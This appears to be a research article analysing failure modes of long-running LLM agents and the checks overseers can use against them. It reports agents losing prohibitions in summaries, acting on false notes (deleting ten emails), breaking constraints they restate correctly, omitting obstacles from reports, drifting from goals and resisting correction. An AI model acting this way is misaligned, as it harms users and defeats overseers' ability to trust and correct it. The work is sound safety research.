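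- Does the failure remove a limit on what the agent may do, or does it only waste effort?
- Does it alter the record an overseer reads, such as a summary, a notes file or a final report?
- Does it persist into later sessions?
- Can someone undo the resulting action?

In the table, E marks an answer based on experiments or logs, and A marks one based on argument. Looping is included for comparison.

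| Failure | Performance falls? | Removes a limit? | Alters the record? | Persists? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost prohibition | Often not (E) | Yes (E) | Yes, the summary omits it (E) | Through later summaries (E) | Depends on the action (A) |
| False note | Often (E) | If it grants a permission (A) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | The note, but perhaps not what the agent did because of it (A) |
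| Goal drift | If the score measures the goal (E) | Sometimes (E) | Not directly (A) | If another agent takes over the history (E) | Depends on the action (A) |
| Unreported impasse | Not if the score relies on the agent's report (A) | Rarely (A) | Yes (E) | If the report becomes a note (A) | Usually (A) |
| Skipped final step | Not if only the main goal counts (A) | If it leaves access open (A) | If the step was the report (A) | Leftover files and settings do (A) | Usually (A) |
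| Loss of the main goal | Usually (A) | Rarely (A) | Yes, the summary omits it (E) | Until someone restates it (A) | Usually (A) |
| Looping | Yes, in time and cost (E) | Rarely (A) | Rarely (A) | Rarely (A) | Mostly (A) |

The rows run from most to least serious. A lost prohibition comes first because it removes a limit and may leave no trace in the results. False notes come next because they can affect many later jobs. Drift can do as much damage as a lost prohibition, but the rule is still in the agent's context, where a reviewer can compare it with what the agent did. The last column is based only on argument because the answer depends mostly on what the agent can access. An agent that works only on a disposable copy can do little permanent harm, whichever failure occurs.

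How often these failures happen also matters, but none of the tests measures it. Salle and colleagues' study of real coding sessions allows a rough estimate. Summaries omitted 37 percent of scope limits, such as not touching a certain file. About half of all omitted constraints came up again, and agents broke 29 percent of those, compared with 19 percent of retained ones. Omissions would then add 0.37 × 0.5 × (0.29 − 0.19) ≈ 0.02 breaches per scope limit, or about 2 per 100. The difference between 29 and 19 percent could be due to chance, so the true figure might be close to zero or several times higher.

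Suppose looping wastes $5 in 15 percent of jobs, or 75 cents per job on average. If each job has one scope limit, losing that limit costs more on average than looping when the average breach costs more than about $40, and deleting a production database costs far more than that.

### Why performance scores miss a lost prohibition

An agent seldom needs a prohibition to finish its task, so its task score can stay the same when a summary omits one. When Salle and colleagues removed GPT-5.4's earlier reasoning before each summary, its score on reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and it fell to the same level when a smaller model wrote the summaries. A developer watching the scores would have caught both problems. But GPT-5.4's ordinary summaries omitted more than half of the anti-cheating rules in the program-rebuilding task, and its scores there barely changed with the compaction threshold.

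With those rules, an agent could score higher by breaking one. An agent that copies the original program should pass more tests than one that writes its own, so losing the rule against copying could look like an improvement.

Checking whether the agent still follows its other instructions may not help either. At turn 13 of Gamage's experiment, Mistral Large 3 included the required incident number in every report but used forbidden bullet points in 63 percent of them. An overseer who checked only for the incident number would have missed these violations.

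Gamage proposes measuring a "safe turn depth" for each rule, the turn at which compliance falls below 50 percent. For the bullet-point rule, this was 10.6 turns for Mistral (95 percent confidence interval 5.0 to 16.7) and 7.1 for Qwen 3.5. Fifty percent is much too low a standard for a ban on touching a production database, but testing each prohibition separately is sensible. The experiment shows that a prohibition can fail unnoticed, though most of the others held up well.

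One objection to ranking lost prohibitions so far above looping is that people notice when a database disappears. But they notice the breach rather than the loss of the rule, and by then it may be too late. They may never discover smaller breaches, such as an edit to a file that was off limits.

The other objection is that looping can do harm. One stuck agent in the vending-machine simulation sent a supplier daily threats, and a coding agent that keeps trying passwords could lock everyone out of the database. Repetition is also a poor warning sign, because successful agents repeat steps too. But a cap on steps or spending will stop a loop even if nobody knows why the agent is stuck. A cap does little to keep an agent from breaking a prohibition, since a single command can be enough to break it.

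### A false summary can mislead the reviewer too

Wang and colleagues observed a mailbox session in which a summary changed a request for suggestions into a task to delete emails. The user then told the agent to continue, and it deleted ten emails.

A reviewer who compared the agent's actions with the summary would find ten deletions that matched the task as the summary described it. The reviewer would need the user's original message to see the violation. The false summary also makes the next instruction riskier. "Continue" is harmless if the task is to make suggestions, and the user has no reason to think that the task has changed.

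Review works best when the reviewer and the agent make different mistakes. Suppose that 5 percent of summaries are false in a way that leads to a violation. If a reviewer who reads the original request catches 90 percent of these violations, the reviewer misses a violation in only 0.5 percent of cases. A reviewer who reads only the summary misses nearly all of the violations.

Agents usually write their own summaries. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it. The rule's absence from the summary could then be a result of the violation rather than its cause. Either way, a reviewer shouldn't treat the summary as independent evidence of which rules applied.

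Linking notes to evidence would help reviewers. The scaffold in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) has a model list the key decisions in each completed task, with later events as evidence that each decision mattered. Each proposed lesson also includes when it applies and when it doesn't. The links to evidence resemble Soar's justifications, except that a model writes them instead of the architecture tracing them. The model could get the evidence wrong too, so a reviewer still needs the original log.

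Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping original records separate from the lessons drawn from them. In their experiments, puzzle-solving agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate records kept them by default, and did better than agents that had to consolidate. They recommend this to improve the agent's accuracy, but it would also let a reviewer check the lessons against the original records.

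### Could drift be protective?

Whether drift is bad depends partly on the goal. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent trying to deceive or manipulate people may have to pursue its aim for a long time, and that current agents' difficulty in doing so limits the danger. Agents that never drift would lack this limitation, and might also be less willing to let people correct or stop them. Arike and colleagues similarly argue that an agent with a hidden goal is more dangerous if it can pursue that goal coherently for a long time. Neither paper tests these arguments.

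Menon and colleagues' trading experiments offer some evidence that resisting drift and accepting correction can go together. The two GPT-5 models resisted drift well and also adopted a rewritten goal, while Qwen3-235B did poorly at both.

But the correction came through the system prompt, which has high priority. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, both GPT models followed the system prompt in every run. Developers usually want this, but it means a user who noticed a harmful goal might be unable to correct the agent by talking to it. The experiments also gave the agent every goal in writing, so they don't test an agent that acquired a bad goal in training and resists changes to it.

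Even if drift sometimes limits harm, it is a poor safeguard. It can weaken good goals and prohibitions as well as bad goals, and nobody can choose when it happens. It is also becoming less common in simple tests as models improve. An agent that never drifts is not necessarily safe, but that is a weak reason to preserve drift when a scaffold can restrict the agent's access or stop it directly.

### Memory and alignment

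An agent's behaviour could also change through what it learns, even if none of its notes are false. Herd (2025) gives an example in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. An agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and saves this conclusion. It still tries to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, but it now applies that goal very differently. Herd argues that agents with lasting memory will be too useful for companies not to build.

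A check for false notes would miss this, because the conclusion isn't clearly false and hasn't lost any conditions, so it isn't memory corruption. Blocking all such changes would be hard, because agents need to learn new beliefs to get better at their work. Herd's evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as chatbots that claimed to be self-aware, but Herd suggested testing the idea with simple agents in text-based worlds.

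One commenter on the post, plex, called this a main reason most current alignment efforts will fail with future systems. Herd replied that aligning the underlying language model still matters, but that current methods probably don't cover what the agent learns later.

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen for Redwood Research, argues that an agent seeking long-term influence has a reason to write notes that pass its values on to later sessions. A rare bad value could therefore become common through a shared memory. Testing before release might not reveal this, because developers can't easily recreate months of accumulated notes. Mallen calls the risk speculative and says there are no clear examples yet. The proposed precautions include keeping memory in readable text, resetting it from time to time and repeating safety tests during deployment.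 But resets would also delete useful lessons, and repeated tests take staff away from work on the next model.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that an agent could learn bad habits from its job, much as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. But the article also says that memory in ordinary language helps overseers, who can inspect it along with the agent's reasoning and actions. An agent that remembers what it did can also explain it better, provided that it is honest.

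### Why a readable record may not guide behaviour

Inspecting an agent's memory is most useful when its contents determine what the agent does. Soar comes close to guaranteeing this, because it cannot select an action that its rules prohibit. If working memory contains a ban on touching the production database and a rule enforces it, a reviewer who reads both can work out what the agent won't do. The agent may still mistake the production address for the test one, or the programmer may have forgotten to write the rule, but a reviewer can look for both problems.

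A sentence that an LLM agent retrieves from memory becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next words. It may have a strong effect or almost none, and an overseer can't tell which by reading it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents depend on what they have stored by giving them raw records of past tasks, lessons drawn from those records, or both, and then altering each kind of memory.

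Replacing the raw records with irrelevant ones usually made performance much worse, but corrupting the lessons, swapping them for unrelated ones or replacing them with meaningless symbols usually made little difference. One agent for web tasks had only lessons. Its success rate fell when the researchers removed them but hardly changed when they substituted symbols, so the presence of text seemed to matter more than its content.

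These tests measured success, so an agent might have acted differently and still succeeded. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also found that many lessons were too vague to guide an agent. A specific rule can have a much larger effect, as Chen found by restoring one that was missing from a summary. LLM agents can follow what they read, but an overseer can't infer from a note alone that an agent will follow it.

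If agents often ignore stored conclusions, a new belief about who counts as a person may change them less than Herd expects. Raw records influenced agents more, so an agent's values might instead shift as it copies its own past behaviour. That would be harder to spot, because its memory might contain no sentence describing the change.

### Four checks and what they would miss

After each compaction, a scaffold can check whether the new context still contains each of the user's rules. Because it can do this before the agent takes another step, this is one of the few checks that could catch a lost prohibition in time. But it is hard to judge whether a rule has survived. When Chen had three models judge the same summaries, one of them marked every rule as lost, and people would soon learn to ignore warnings like that. A keyword search can miss real losses by accepting a weakened version of a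 rule. No comparison can catch the loss of a rule that was never listed, or an agent disobeying a rule it can still read.

**Goals and permissions belong in a record that the agent can't rewrite.** In Chen's tests on three models, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. The rate didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which the scaffold preserved. Someone still has to keep the protected record up to date. If the user lifts a code freeze but the record doesn't change, the agent has a false note that it can't correct. Chen's version also works only for rules that someone can quote, so it misses limits that the user assumed were obvious. And because a model can't reliably tell who wrote a text, Chen argues that the authority to change a rule has to come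 from outside the text it reads.

A scaffold can enforce some permissions in code, for example by refusing every connection to the production database. This works even if the agent has drifted or its summary has lost the rule. However, code blocks only the actions that somebody anticipated. An agent that can't connect to the database might still damage it by editing a settings file that the live system uses.

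**Overseers can ask an agent to state its goal.** Arike and colleagues did this at the end of their trading runs and had another model classify the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, never stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions. GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, did so in a large majority of runs. This is encouraging, but it compares only four models from 2024 in one setting. It also doesn't establish that asking would catch a particular run that has drifted, only that models that drift more state conflicting goals more often.

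*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) found a serious gap in this check. Seven models wrote research proposals under five to eight firm constraints, then revised them over several turns in response to requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the brief. The restatements were about 97 percent accurate, and most of the shortfall came from answers that ran out of space. Yet many proposals no longer satisfied the constraints.

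How often the models stretched or broke constraints they had restated correctly is uncertain, because the judges disagreed. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, GPT-5.4 did this in 8 percent of runs, compared with 42 percent when GPT-5.4 judged the same runs. Opus put Llama 3.3 70B at 93 percent, but it classified most failures across the models as stretches rather than outright violations. Human raters, who scored a smaller set, found outright violations in 37 percent of proposals written under pressure and 8 percent of those written in one attempt.

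The two experiments cover different failures. A drifting trading agent had often replaced one goal with another, so its stated goal could reveal the change. Kruthof's models were still working on the same proposal and could copy the constraints from the conversation. Asking an agent for its goal may therefore reveal a changed goal but miss a broken constraint. For example, a coding agent could correctly say that it must not touch the production database and then touch it. Making the agent review its constraints may not prevent this, since adding two such reviews reduced these failures in only some of Kruthof's models.

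Developers could require the final report to list every command that failed, what the agent tried instead and what remains undone. Extra instructions have already led OpenAI's newer models to omit fewer obstacles from their reports, so this simple change is worth trying. In case the agent still leaves out the obstacle that mattered, the scaffold could also attach its own list of failed commands. Neither measure would help when a command fails without an error message, as happened to the agent that built a website in the wrong folder.
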